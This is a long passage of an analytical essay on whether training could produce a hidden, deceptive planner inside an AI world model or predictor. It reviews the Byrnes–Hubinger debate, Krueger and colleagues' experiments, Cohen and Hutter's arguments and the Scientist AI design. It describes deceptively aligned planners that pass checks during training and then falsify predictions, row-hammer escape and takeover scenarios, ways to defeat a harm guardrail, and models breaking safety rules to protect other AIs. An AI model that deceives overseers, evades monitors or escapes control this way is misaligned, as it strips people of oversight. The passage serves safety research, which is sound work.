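Belief propagation makes such updates across the whole network by passing numbers between neighbouring variables. Programmers write that procedure, and learning only fills in the probabilities and perhaps adds variables. A hidden planner whose goal was to get the robot onto the ramp would need some link from the benefits of the ramp to the variable for the door, and that link would look odd to anyone who inspected the network.

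A deep network has no such restriction. Byrnes points out that we don't know what calculations are happening in layer 100 of a 200-layer network. His 2021 post makes no assumption about the architecture, so it has to cover deep networks too, and he ends it only slightly optimistic, though he says he is much more optimistic if the world model isn't a deep network.

Even a graphical model could in principle contain a planner. If a variable's probability table contains only zeros and ones, the variable behaves like a logic gate, and enough such variables can encode any circuit. The model's structure still makes a planner harder to form by accident and easier to notice. But noticing one gets harder as the model grows, because variables learned from camera images aren't labelled.

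A bigger difficulty is that DreamerV3, MuZero and V-JEPA 2 all use deep networks. The alignment researcher Abram Demski raised a related point in 2021 while discussing Byrnes's threat model with him. Demski thought a value function that scores abstract concepts, like Byrnes's, suited systems that do explicit probabilistic reasoning. In a neural network, he found it more natural to make the value another output of the world-model network, or a function of a state vector the network produces.

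Byrnes accepted this. He had been thinking of more brain-like networks, which divide a scene into components, and he weakened his claim to say that "she is differentiating both sides of the equation" can have a different value from "she is writing down a bunch of funny symbols", even if both descriptions come from the same image. The weaker claim is true of almost any good agent, but it doesn't imply two separate data structures. If one network outputs both prediction and value, the two outputs share the layers beneath them.

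Byrnes is also thinking of the brain, where his world model corresponds roughly to the parts of the neocortex outside the frontal lobes. As far as he can tell, these parts learn only from prediction errors, while other parts of the brain make the decisions. He admits that he is oversimplifying. If he is broadly right, the human brain has a powerful predictor that works beside a planner and doesn't obviously contain a second one. This is encouraging for brain-like designs, but a transformer need not have the same limits.

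### No credit for achieving things

A world model trained on prediction error is rewarded for accurate predictions, whatever happens to the agent. Byrnes calls a behaviour incentivised if a little of it improves a network's score and more of it improves the score further. Planning meets this definition in the reinforcement learning settings of the 2019 paper, where a crude planner earns slightly more reward than no planner, so gradient descent improves it. Byrnes accepts that deceptive alignment often meets it too in those settings.

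A short calculation shows why steering the agent fails the test in a predictor. Let $p(x)$ be the true probability of an event given the input $x$, and let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A hidden planner would change the prediction by $\delta(x)$, and $w$ measures how much influence it has on the output. The expected squared error is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-p-w\delta)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(y-p)^2\big]+w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta^2\big]$$

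The formula has no term linear in $w$ because the errors of a perfect forecast don't correlate with anything in the input. Changing the probability of an open door from 80% to 30% makes $\delta$ equal to −0.5, which adds 0.0025 to the expected error if $w$ is 0.1 and 0.25 if $w$ is 1. The added error doesn't depend on whether the false prediction gets the robot onto the ramp.

However, the formula applies only to predictions that training compares with data, and a robot that turns left never checks the door. A hidden planner could escape correction by falsifying only its predictions about actions that the robot then avoids. Exploration makes this harder, because if the robot turned right 5% of the time regardless of the prediction, 1,000 such junctions would provide about 50 checks.

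A deceptively aligned planner would also pass those checks, since it makes no false predictions during training and $\delta$ is zero throughout. Its loss is then the same as an honest predictor's, and which of the two training finds may depend on which is simpler. Hubinger raised this simplicity objection to the 2021 post.

Byrnes answered that the case for simplicity comes from agents such as robots. A robot's network has to plan to earn any reward, so it will contain planning machinery whatever goal that machinery serves. A predictor doesn't need that machinery. He then raised a possible objection, that planning might not be a separate component and might come automatically with abilities a predictor needs anyway, such as building predictive models and searching over strategies. Hubinger confirmed that this was basically his view, but Byrnes was inclined to disagree with it.

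Hubinger's reply reduces the difference between the two kinds of network but doesn't reverse it, because a hidden planner still needs a goal of its own, which training on prediction error doesn't reward. But this is a small disadvantage, and quirks of gradient descent might be enough to overcome it.

The argument assumes that only prediction errors train the world model, so it does not cover MuZero, whose reward, value and policy losses all train its model.

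### A planner that is already there

Training is less likely to produce a planner inside the network if the agent already has a separate one. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues call this hard-coded optimisation in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*. Programmers write the search, and the network supplies only the objective that the search uses. The stronger the built-in search, the less searching the network has to do. Their example is Monte Carlo tree search, which MuZero uses.

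In the toy model, which trades tuning in advance against the network's own search, a built-in search reduces the pressure for internal search only if we add the assumption that extra bits eventually stop being useful. Without that assumption, a built-in search that contributes the same number of bits in every situation raises the total by a constant, so the best amount of internal search stays the same.

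Suppose each of 100 situations requires 50 bits and training supplies 1,000 in total. Tuning alone gives each situation 10 bits, so the network would have to do its own search to perform well. If a built-in search supplies 45 bits for each situation, tuning can provide the other five with half its budget, and an internal search would add nothing.

A participant in the 2022 discussion made the same argument about LeCun's design, asking what would create pressure for another optimiser when the architecture as a whole already is one. Someone replied that every module would do its job better by optimising something.

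The reply is correct, and it shows the main limit of this argument. Hubinger and colleagues refer to built-in optimisation "that is relevant for the task", and choosing actions is not the world model's task. A planner that compares going left with going right doesn't help to interpret a blurred image of a door, so the world model may still need to search over interpretations. Designers could build in that search too. Byrnes expects future world models to include probabilistic programming, in which the system searches over possible descriptions of how the data arose and keeps the one that fits best. The world model would then be an optimiser by design, with a criterion written by people.

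A purely predictive world model is under little pressure to learn to plan, so adding a separate planner does little to reduce that pressure. The separate planner matters more for the actor, which would otherwise have to do all the planning itself, and for agents that are a single network trained on reward.

A built-in planner can also create pressure for a hidden one, as MuZero's does when the network is trained to match its search results. A chess network that learned from explicit search did acquire some internal look-ahead. And if the built-in search covers only five steps, the critic has to estimate everything after that, and planning further ahead might improve its estimates.

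### Predictions that take the action as given

The commenter on the 2023 post pressed a similar point about the actor and the critic. The functions that they approximate refer to each other explicitly:

$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[r+\gamma V(s')\big],\qquad \pi(s)=\arg\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

The critic's value $V$ depends on what the actor's policy $\pi$ will do, and the policy depends on the value. We should therefore expect planning inside the critic or evaluation inside the actor. The commenter added that such an agent could also fail if the critic doesn't learn to approximate the value function well, or if the actor learns to maximise something other than the critic's output.

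The world model is better protected, because its target, $p(s'\mid s,a)$, takes the action as given and refers to neither the value nor the policy. Without the action, it would have to predict

$$p(s'\mid s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,p(s'\mid s,a)$$

and the factor $\pi(a\mid s)$ is a forecast of the agent's own choice. At the junction, a world model that had to forecast the robot's turn would gain by reproducing the planner's comparison of the options, along with the values behind it. In Byrnes's design, the planner's plans and actions are visible to the world model, so it doesn't need to.

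This is probably the most straightforward of the six arguments, because anyone can check whether the model receives the action. But it applies only if the model receives every action up to the step it predicts. If the model receives only the next action and has to predict the scene ten steps later, it must also predict the other nine actions. DreamerV3 avoids this problem by having the actor supply an action at every imagined step.

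The problem returns with abstract plans. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes points out that people predict weeks ahead by using expectations at several timescales, not by stepping through every fraction of a second. The plan "I'm gonna drive to the grocery store then buy bread" has only two steps, each taking many minutes, and it shapes more detailed expectations along the way. A "closed" sign on the shop contradicts both what the person expected to see and the whole plan.

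If the robot's plan is "deliver the parcel", its world model has to fill in the route, which means predicting the planner's later decisions. Imitating the planner would therefore improve the model's predictions after all. The goal would come from the plan given to the model, but the model would still contain the planning machinery that Hubinger's objection assumes.

Being given its own agent's actions doesn't help the model predict what other agents will do either. Suppose a second delivery robot runs the same software in the same building. The first robot's world model receives camera images of the second robot but isn't given its actions. Predicting the second robot's behaviour well could require a fairly complete model of an agent much like the first robot.

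### Short queries and other readers

Byrnes pictures a world model that does a relatively limited amount of computation, interacts with the value function and the planner, and then receives another query. With four possible actions at each step, a full search five steps ahead requires 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,364 predictions. If a hidden planner ran the same search inside every query, the agent would need about 1.9 million predictions. Designers who want a fast agent are unlikely to give each query enough computation for a hidden search.

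The way the designed planner queries the world model also limits a hidden planner. When the designed planner compares possible futures, it usually starts each one from the same stored state, so anything the world model computed while predicting a left turn is unavailable when it predicts a right turn. Intermediate results can accumulate along one imagined future, or along the agent's real history, but not across alternatives.

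Memory would remove this limit. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described a network that stores information between episodes as an extreme case that would favour mesa-optimisers, and called such an architecture "completely hypothetical". A world model that kept private notes between queries would come close to such a design.

The argument from computation is weaker than it seems because a useful planner doesn't have to run a full search. For example, MuZero's policy network plays Atari well without search, and a large world model could contain an equally compact planner. The limit on computation per query is therefore stronger evidence against elaborate planning than against planning in general, and it rules out less as networks grow.

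Byrnes also mentions that other subsystems would constantly read the variables in a graphical model and attach values to them. He thinks this makes hidden calculations less likely, but doesn't explain how. Perhaps if a variable in a hidden plan were repeatedly active before disappointing results, its value would fall and the designed planner would avoid plans that activated it.

This would work only against a hidden planner that reduced the agent's reward. The value function learns to predict reward, not to recognise planners, and a deceptively aligned planner would be associated with good results during training. Adding modules that read the world model also increases the number of modules a hidden planner could mislead.

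As a mitigation, Byrnes suggests that a self-aware, aligned agent could learn not to emulate in its head an algorithm that it doesn't understand and that might be hostile, or to do so only in a very secure sandbox. This precaution would be part of the agent's value function and planner, much as people learn to avoid certain risks. A reader of the 2021 post objected that inner agents might arise early in training and take over before the agent was competent enough to be careful. Byrnes agreed that good motivations would have to come before dangerous abilities, and said he disliked such races and wished he had better ideas for avoiding them. The precaution also requires the agent to be aligned, and Byrnes thinks nobody has yet solved how to produce an aligned agent.

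### Who writes the learning algorithm?

Evolution searched over designs for whole animals, and one of those designs was a planner with goals of its own. Byrnes doesn't expect people to build AI through this kind of search. In 2020 he contrasted it with what he called a steered optimiser, in which people write the algorithm for learning and planning, and a separate process guides that algorithm while it runs.

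| | Search over algorithms | Steered optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Outer layer | Runs the inner algorithm, scores it and changes it, for instance by gradient descent | Watches the inner algorithm as it runs and sends rewards or other signals |
| Inner layer | Whatever algorithm the search finds | A known algorithm for learning, modelling, planning and acting |
| Goal of the inner layer | There may be none, and by default nobody knows what it is | It forms goals from the signals, but by default nobody knows its current goals |
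| Readability | Unreadable throughout | Simple at first, then harder to read as it learns |
| Training episodes | Probably millions | Perhaps only one |

Byrnes views the human neocortex as a steered optimiser. When someone tries a new food and finds it delicious, older parts of the brain send a signal that gives the neocortex a new goal. The neocortex may then make elaborate plans to achieve it, such as shopping at a different supermarket. Programmers would likewise have to steer an AI towards a goal such as making paperclips, once it had learned the relevant concept.

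A steered optimiser has its own alignment problem, because it may come to understand the steering and resist it, as people do when they refuse to try a drug for fear of becoming addicted. The design therefore gives no assurance that the agent is safe. It is relevant to hidden planners only because people wrote the agent's planner, so training didn't have to discover one.

Byrnes later explained the contrast with an analogy to software. The human genome corresponds to the code that programmers write, a lifetime of learning to a training run, and evolution at most to an automatic search for good settings, such as the learning rate. He estimates that in current machine learning such a search contributes a few dozen or a few hundred bits to the learning algorithm. He thinks the term "mesa-optimiser", as normally used, belongs to the evolutionary way of building AI.

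A reader asked Byrnes, in effect, whether the learned part of such a system could come to contain a second complete agent, with its own world model and value function, if it could implement any computable function. Byrnes agreed that it could in principle, but in practice he expects the learned part to be narrowly suited to querying and updating a world model, and unable to run another full agent.

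That answer makes the argument about authorship depend on the argument about structure. People wrote the update rule for DreamerV3, but the rule adjusts the weights of a large recurrent network, and different weights implement different algorithms. In 2020, Byrnes himself used gradient descent on a recurrent network as his example of a search over algorithms. Writing the agent's overall design by hand moves that search into the modules rather than ending it.

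Demski's objection concerns the same assumption. Byrnes expects that capable agents will have to keep changing their weights after release, and Demski found this implausible. He said GPT-3 had persuaded developers that the best route to continual learning was a huge amount of training in advance, on data so varied that the network learns how to learn. The network can then pick up an idea from a conversation and hold it in its activations (the temporary values it computes from its input) while its weights stay fixed.

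Demski called this mesa-learning. His quick reaction was to suggest that Byrnes dismissed it for the same reasons as mesa-optimisation. In both cases, a general process that nobody wrote would arise inside a network, and Byrnes expected the written algorithm to do the job instead. Byrnes has since defended continual learning on the ground that it needs only one way to handle new information, whereas a language model has to change its weights during training and use another method afterwards.

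Language models largely support Demski on this point. They learn new tasks from their input without any change to their weights, using procedures that nobody wrote. This is good evidence against assuming that a network runs only the learning algorithm its designers gave it. It is weaker evidence for a hidden planner, because learning from the input improves predictions directly, so gradient descent favours it. There is no comparable pressure for a predictor to develop a separate goal.

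Demski's forecast also matters for deception, because a deceptively aligned planner can again expect the threat of modification to end if developers freeze the weights at release and rely on learning in the activations.

### When the case holds

The six arguments are not independent, so if one fails for a system, others are likely to fail too. Making the world model a large transformer weakens both the argument from structure and the argument from authorship, and if the model is also trained partly on value, it no longer learns only from prediction error. Two of the better arguments still apply to a deep network, such as V-JEPA 2, that learns only from prediction error and is given every action. MuZero is also given the actions, but its training signal favours planning.

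| Feature of the system | Strengthens the case | Weakens the case |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the world model | Variables and links with known roles | A large, general-purpose deep network |
| Training signal | Prediction error alone | Gradients from reward, value or policy losses |
| Checks on predictions | Exploration and deliberate tests | Data only from actions that the planner prefers |
| Designed planner | Does nearly all the planning that the task needs | Leaves much to other modules, or trains them to imitate it |
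| Search over interpretations | Designers build it in, with a known criterion | Training has to discover it |
| Actions | The model receives every step | Labels are missing, or the model receives only an abstract plan |
| Other agents in the data | Few, with simple behaviour | Many planners, including copies of the agent |
| Computation per query | Short and fixed, with no private memory between queries | Long reasoning or persistent memory |
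| Link to the value function | It reads the world model without training it | Both are outputs of one network |
| Learning after release | The weights keep changing by a known rule | The weights are frozen, and learning happens in the activations |
| Source of the agent's design | People write the main parts and the learning rules | An automated search produces whole agents |

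## Could a planner inside a predictor affect the outside world?

The case against a hidden planner is weaker when the world model is a large neural network, but Byrnes has a second argument that allows for search inside the predictor. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, he argues that trying to rule out computation aimed at real-world effects is more promising than trying to rule out mesa-optimisers altogether. Training encourages a predictor to search over interpretations because this helps it predict, but in his view aiming at outside effects doesn't.

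### Within-universe and fourth-wall-breaking processing

Every step in a running program has consequences. Some stay inside the intended algorithm, as when a change in one number changes a later one. These would be the same if the program ran in encrypted form on a computer sealed off from the outside world. Other consequences pass through the outside world, as when someone sees a number on a screen and buys a share.

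Byrnes calls processing "within-universe" if no step is more likely to happen because of its anticipated effects outside the algorithm. If anticipated outside effects make any step more likely, the processing is "fourth-wall-breaking", named after actors who address the audience.

A simulated robot that learns to cross a simulated room does only within-universe processing. It chooses movements for their effects, but the room is part of the program. A predictor that receives its own internal activations as extra targets can also stay within-universe, as long as it only predicts them. Its processing would no longer be within-universe if it changed its current activations to make the next targets easier to predict.

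A physical robot that learns by reinforcement is fourth-wall-breaking from early on. When a random movement earns a reward, the robot repeats it, partly because of what the movement did in the real world. This counts even if the robot makes no explicit forecast. Another example is deliberate row-hammering, reading one row of a memory chip so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. A program that did this by accident would still be within-universe, but one that did it more often than chance would almost certainly not be.

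The definition classifies a step by the reasons for it, because any useful prediction has outside effects. The delivery robot's forecast about the door is within-universe if it is based only on the evidence, even though it determines which way the robot turns. A hidden planner that falsifies the forecast to get the robot onto the ramp is fourth-wall-breaking.

### Training on answers that are already fixed

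Byrnes recommends three precautions, which he calls "easy wins". One is postdictive learning, in which the model learns by guessing data that are already fixed. GPT-3, for example, learned to guess words that people had usually written years earlier. Byrnes thinks brains mostly learn this way too. If he opens a parcel expecting a book and finds a screwdriver, light from the screwdriver has already reached his eye by the time his expectation fails.

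True predictive learning is rarer. Suppose a passenger boards a train at 8:00 and predicts that it will arrive before its scheduled time of 9:00, but it arrives at 9:15. To learn this way, the passenger would have to return to what they knew at 8:00 and work out how they should have reasoned then. Byrnes thinks few people do this, apart from some unusually careful forecasters and investors.

The difference matters when a forecast can influence the outcome. Let $\hat y$ be the forecast and $y(\hat y)$ the outcome that follows it. The squared error changes with the forecast at the rate

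$$\frac{d}{d\hat y}\big(\hat y-y(\hat y)\big)^2=2\,(\hat y-y)\left(1-\frac{dy}{d\hat y}\right)$$

The term $dy/d\hat y$ measures how much the forecast moves the outcome. A learner that followed the whole expression could reduce its error by making its forecasts come true. When the data are already fixed, the term is zero, so the learner can reduce its error only by guessing better. The model still becomes good at forecasting future events, because patterns that explain past data usually continue.

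This protects the world model more than the value function. Byrnes notes that temporal-difference learning is predictive, because the agent acts on a state's value before updating it. Training could therefore create a bad incentive if the value function had some unusual way of influencing events.

Even in the world model, a prediction that can't affect the outcome it predicts may affect a later one. For example, the robot's prediction about the door helps determine which corridor it films next.

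### Following the program rather than the results

Another precaution is to train with backpropagation instead of trial and error. Let $f(\theta)$ be the loss as the program defines it and $F(\theta)$ the number that ends up in memory. The two are normally equal, but suppose a certain setting of the weights happens to flip a bit, so that a loss of 2.0 appears in memory as 0.1.

A trial-and-error method that keeps whichever weights have the lowest recorded loss would keep this setting and then refine it. So would a method that estimates slopes by nudging each weight and running the program again. Backpropagation calculates $\nabla f$ from the operations in the program, which don't include the bit flip, so the next update is as likely to lose the setting as to keep it. Byrnes admits that a flipped bit could also corrupt the gradient calculation, but backpropagation wouldn't then search for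 more reliable ways of corrupting it.

Backpropagation leaves out a forecast's influence on later data because that influence passes through the outside world, but a method that selects models by their results includes it.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested how much this matters. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's data caused by its own outputs. In one test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round.

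If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, honest forecasts give a total expected squared error of 2 per round. Always forecasting slightly more than 0.5 for the first number raises its error from 1 to about 1.25 but removes the error on the second, so the total falls to about 1.25. This is postdictive learning in Byrnes's sense because no forecast can change the number it is scored against, and the reduction in error comes one round later.

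The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the immediate reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages a reward of 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should consider only the immediate reward and defect.

Ordinary training nearly always produced the intended behaviour in both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. They did not change the loss or the rewards. With large populations, the learners often sacrificed accuracy or reward in one round to benefit in the next, and this was more common when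 selection was more frequent. A learner that happened to do this had easier data later, scored better and was copied.

Cooperation also appeared without an outer loop. An agent trained with Q-learning, which estimates the reward for each action, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, although its discount factor was zero. The agent usually repeated its last move, so it mostly cooperated right after having cooperated, when rewards were higher. It therefore overestimated the immediate reward for cooperating.

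Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent these failures by rotating the learners through copies of the environment, so that any benefit from a sacrifice went to a different learner. This reduced the failures nearly to the level of ordinary training, but the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time when there were ten of them and selection happened at every step.

Rotation did not work well in a simulated news service, where showing people an article increased their interest in its topic and uninteresting articles drove them away. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner but also changed the users and their interests faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate.

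None of this required a planner. In the first test, the learner consisted of only two adjustable numbers. The experiments support Byrnes's warning about trial and error but don't measure how likely gradient descent is to build a planner in a large network. They also show that the loss function alone doesn't determine what a system learns to exploit. If developers release several versions of a predictor and keep the one with the best results, they are running an outer loop too.

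### Acting on forecasts without the model's knowledge

The third precaution is not to act on a model's predictions without giving it the information that people are doing so. Byrnes imagines people who secretly watch a model's predictions of share prices. If the model keeps predicting a rise that doesn't come, they conclude that the share is undervalued and buy it, which raises the price. If it keeps predicting a fall, they do nothing, because they don't like betting against shares. Predictions of a fall therefore turn out wrong more often than predictions of a rise, and the model gradually stops predicting falls.

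As an invented example, suppose a share rises on 50% of days if nobody interferes and on 80% if these people buy. They buy whenever the model's predicted probability of a rise is above 50%. If random variation in training moves this prediction from 50% to 52%, they start buying, the share rises on 80% of days, and ordinary updates move the prediction towards 80%. Once it reaches 80%, it matches the data, so further updates keep it there. If the prediction instead falls to 48%, nobody buys, and updates bring it back to 50%, where the next random change may take it above the threshold.

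Each price is already fixed when the model learns from it, and backpropagation makes every update, so the other two precautions don't prevent the drift. Byrnes couldn't immediately think of a plausible-sounding catastrophe, but he thinks the effect is probably dangerous and almost certainly unwanted.

He suggests three ways to avoid it. People can leave the model alone until training ends, then inspect what it has learned. They can read its predictions but make sure nothing they do as a result gets back into its data. Or they can include their own actions in its data, so that it learns that the price rose because they read its forecast and bought. A model-based agent does the third by default, because its world model receives the planner's actions.

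Including the purchases corrects the model's picture of the market but doesn't settle which probability of a rise it will publish, if it has to publish just one. Either 80% or 50% would turn out to be accurate if published, so something other than accuracy has to determine the choice.

Byrnes also describes a reasoning error that could have a similar effect. Suppose the delivery robot's camera shows smoke. A fire would mean evacuating the building, and evacuations are rare. The world model should raise its probability of an evacuation, but it might lower its probability of a fire instead. If it made the same mistake about the consequences of its own forecasts, it would favour forecasts with unsurprising results. Byrnes once thought this problem very important, but by 2021 he expected it to fade during training, like other reasoning errors.

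### Byrnes and Hubinger on simplicity

All three precautions remove incentives, but Hubinger argued in the discussion under *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* that a dangerous planner might arise without an incentive.

Hubinger said that within-universe search "can be arbitrarily scary" if nobody can rule out deception. He noted that a deceptive model improves its training score through its normal outputs, so it doesn't need tricks such as flipping bits. Byrnes replied that his definition excludes such a model. He argued that if no step in a program happens because of its effects on the outside world, the program won't steal computing power or resist being switched off, except by a freak accident. Hubinger answered that a model can try to change the world even if training never selected it for doing so. He expects deception mainly because deceptive models are simple.

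Byrnes was confident that a model that does only within-universe processing is safe, but he called his view that suitable training will produce such a model "really just a low-confidence hunch".

Byrnes imagined a weight with the value 1.2345 to show that the definition doesn't depend on what training selected for. The weight might have this value because the best-scoring model happens to have it, and also because the value is part of a strategy for row-hammering the computer. In the second case, the value would be different if memory chips lacked the flaw that row-hammering exploits. Both explanations can be true at once, and the second is enough to make the processing fourth-wall-breaking. Hubinger accepted this but still disputed the hunch, which Byrnes had defended by saying that nothing encourages a predictor to consider its outside effects. Hubinger replied that simplicity could.

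Byrnes answered that a predictor has no need for real-world planning. The disagreement therefore depends on whether such planning is a separate ability. If it needs machinery of its own, Byrnes is right that a predictor without it is simpler. But Hubinger thinks it comes with abilities that a predictor needs anyway, in which case leaving it out would make the predictor little or no simpler.

Neither of them offered evidence for his view of this premise, and whether it is true may depend on how much planning the data contain. Even in a network that has to represent people's plans, the planning routine would become dangerous only if it treated the network's own outputs as actions that affect the world.

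### What a subagent would learn about its actions

Cohen and Hutter argue that a planner inside an imitator would probably not learn that its actions affect the outside world. They are responding to an argument by Yudkowsky that starts from a harmless kind of search. Good prediction sometimes requires choosing what to think about, and a part of the network, which Cohen and Hutter call a subagent, might make these choices with the goal of predicting accurately. Yudkowsky argues that the subagent would then seek control over humanity, because such control would help with almost any goal.

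Cohen and Hutter reply that a subagent needs a model of what its actions do, and that two such models would fit its experience. In Model N, its choices affect only the current computation. For example, examining the shadow under the door leads to a smaller error than examining the handle. Model M includes everything in Model N and adds that the choices change the state of a computer on Earth, which can affect other things. Both models are right about every past choice, because no choice has had an outside effect that was visible before the computation ended. If Model M takes 40 more bits to describe, a preference for short descriptions gives it about a trillionth of the weight of Model N.

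Cohen and Hutter argue that Model M would need more than a few extra bits even if the predictor already has a detailed model of Earth, including its computers. A planner has to evaluate actions it will not take, and an accurate description of Earth contains only the actions it does take. The subagent would need additional rules for inserting each possible choice into that description at the right computer, and the physics of the modelled world doesn't supply them.

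Another objection is that the subagent might discover an outside effect by accident, perhaps by flipping a bit. Cohen and Hutter consider this very unlikely, because engineers design computers so that normal activity doesn't cause such effects. The subagent also has no reason to look for an outside effect unless it already believes that such effects exist.

Cohen and Hutter use similar reasoning against deceptive alignment in imitators. A deceptive subagent has to believe that it lives in a program on Earth, that its outputs during training affect how its weights change, and that its later outputs will affect the world. But the environment a subagent needs to understand can end when the current computation ends. The subagent also doesn't need a view about which part of the world it "is", since a planner can compare the consequences of actions without one. Cohen and Hutter add that the 2019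 paper's examples of deceptive alignment involve reinforcement learning agents, not imitators.

If they are right, Hubinger's premise isn't enough, because a predictor might gain planning machinery as a by-product and still lack the belief that would make that machinery dangerous. Their argument is strongest for a network that learns from a fixed dataset and keeps no memory between inputs. It is harder to apply to the world model in a working robot, because the model's forecasts influence where the robot goes and therefore what the camera records. If the world model keeps a memory from frame to frame, that memory could contain both the forecasts and their results, and only Model M would explain the connection.

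### Simulated people who suspect a simulation

Byrnes doesn't think the barrier between the two kinds of processing is perfect, and he uses humans as a counterexample. Some people believe that our world is a simulation, and a few of them might try to influence whoever is running it. If they were right, the people running the simulation would observe a great deal of within-universe processing and occasional attempts to affect the world outside. Byrnes thinks this is a small step for people, who already choose actions for their consequences and are unsure what the world is like. It would be a larger step for a predictor that chooses no actions.

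But a predictor may have to model such people. Byrnes imagines a world model simulating someone like himself, who suspects he is in a simulation and tries to hack into the reality outside it. As the predictor works out step by step what he would do, its computation happens to row-hammer the computer, and the simulated man takes control of the predictor. Byrnes finds the logic "pretty sound" but is mildly optimistic, because he sees this as a special case of dealing with hostile agents, which a capable AI will have to learn to do anyway.

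Cohen and Hutter point out that predicting people never requires plans whose actions are changes to the computer's own memory. This scenario avoids that point because the man's plan consists of such changes. But the predictor would have to simulate him in extreme detail. If it merely concluded "he will try to escape", it would not carry out any of his steps. The hardware is also an obstacle, because a standard dense network reads the same weights in the same order whatever its input. The content of a simulated thought therefore has little effect on which rows of memory the computer reads, or how often.

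A simulated character could affect the world more easily through the predictor's normal outputs. Cohen and Hutter discuss a scenario from a story by Gwern Branwen, who considers it plausible enough to discuss but not likely. In the scenario, a text predictor starts to treat its recent output as the beginning of a story about a superintelligent AI. It continues the story the way it predicts such stories would go, and the AI takes over the world.

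Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has no reason to prefer this explanation of its text unless someone has deliberately started such a story. Even then, it would write what a human author would, and human authors can describe a takeover but can't produce a plan that would work in reality, even if someone connected the character's commands to the internet. This argument depends on the predictor staying close to human ability, and it doesn't rule out lesser harms that a person could plan.

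### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a predictor designed to have no goals. Scientist AI would combine a world model that generates theories to explain data with a component that answers questions in probabilities. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that estimates the harm an AI agent's proposed action might do.

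One proposal for keeping agency out of a predictor is to make its training objective independent of any interaction with the real world, and to have it predict what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. An election forecast would then not depend on how voters might react to the forecast.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in more detail. The design is meant to remove two sources of unwanted goals: imitating people and selecting a model for its effects.

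To keep the predictor from imitating people, Bengio and colleagues would rewrite the training data. If a text contains the sentence "I must not be switched off", the dataset would record who wrote it, where and when. This record is true whatever we think of the sentence. To explain why an author made a factual claim, the predictor also has to estimate whether the claim is true. People would then ask the predictor what is true, and it would not have to imitate what someone would say. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitating human drives could explain why some current models break safety rules to protect other AIs. Bengio and colleagues specify what the rewriting has to achieve, but they have not finished an algorithm for it.

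They guard against selection for effects by requiring what they call consequence-invariant training. Nothing in training may reward, penalise or select a version of the predictor because of the effects its answers have after release. This also rules out choosing between saved versions by their errors after release, which would be an outer loop much like the one Krueger and colleagues added. Developers may use later observations as data for a new training run, but not as feedback in the current one.

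An example in the 2026 paper shows that an accurate predictor can still steer outcomes. A number moves up or down by 1 at each step. If the predictor publishes a probability of an upward move between 1/4 and 3/4, that becomes the true probability, so every forecast in this range is accurate. The predictor could steer the number toward 5 by publishing 3/4 whenever the number is below 5 and 1/4 whenever it is above.

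A consequence-invariant predictor has to treat mirror-image futures alike, so if it publishes 3/4 when the number is 3, it must publish 1/4 when the number is −3. This rules out steering the number to 5, which would require publishing 3/4 in both cases, but still allows steering it to 0, which requires 1/4 at 3 and 3/4 at −3. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say the protection depends on how many such symmetries a situation has. They also require only the training process to have the symmetry, because a partly trained predictor will almost certainly violate it.

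For self-fulfilling forecasts, the predictor estimates what will happen if we publish a given probability. In the share example, its estimates would show that either 80% or 50% would prove accurate if published. Ordinary code outside the predictor, called the scaffold, would then choose between them using written rules that people can check.

The scaffold also contains the guardrail. The guardrail queries the predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld, then compares the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, the log-odds would rise from −4.60 to −3.89, an increase of 0.70. With a limit of 0.5 on this increase, the scaffold would withhold the answer.

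A hidden planner could defeat this by giving false estimates of harm. The objective in the 2026 design has a single best solution, the probabilities that follow from the data and the starting assumptions, so a predictor that gave false answers could not be the best solution. But real training stops before it reaches the optimum and checks only a sample of the possible questions. Bengio and colleagues therefore prove a bound that applies throughout training:

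$$P(\text{dangerous predictor})\le C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by their loss. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors in a group. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ is one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

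They expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Suppose the predictor guards a mental-health chatbot and, to cause serious harm, would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is $10^{-20{,}000}$. They present this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

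A hidden planner would make the errors depend on one another, because a single goal could produce all 10,000. If such a planner took 100 more bits to specify than an honest predictor, a length-based estimate would put its share nearer $10^{-30}$. That is still very small, but far larger than $10^{-20{,}000}$, and a bias in training towards simple networks might increase it.

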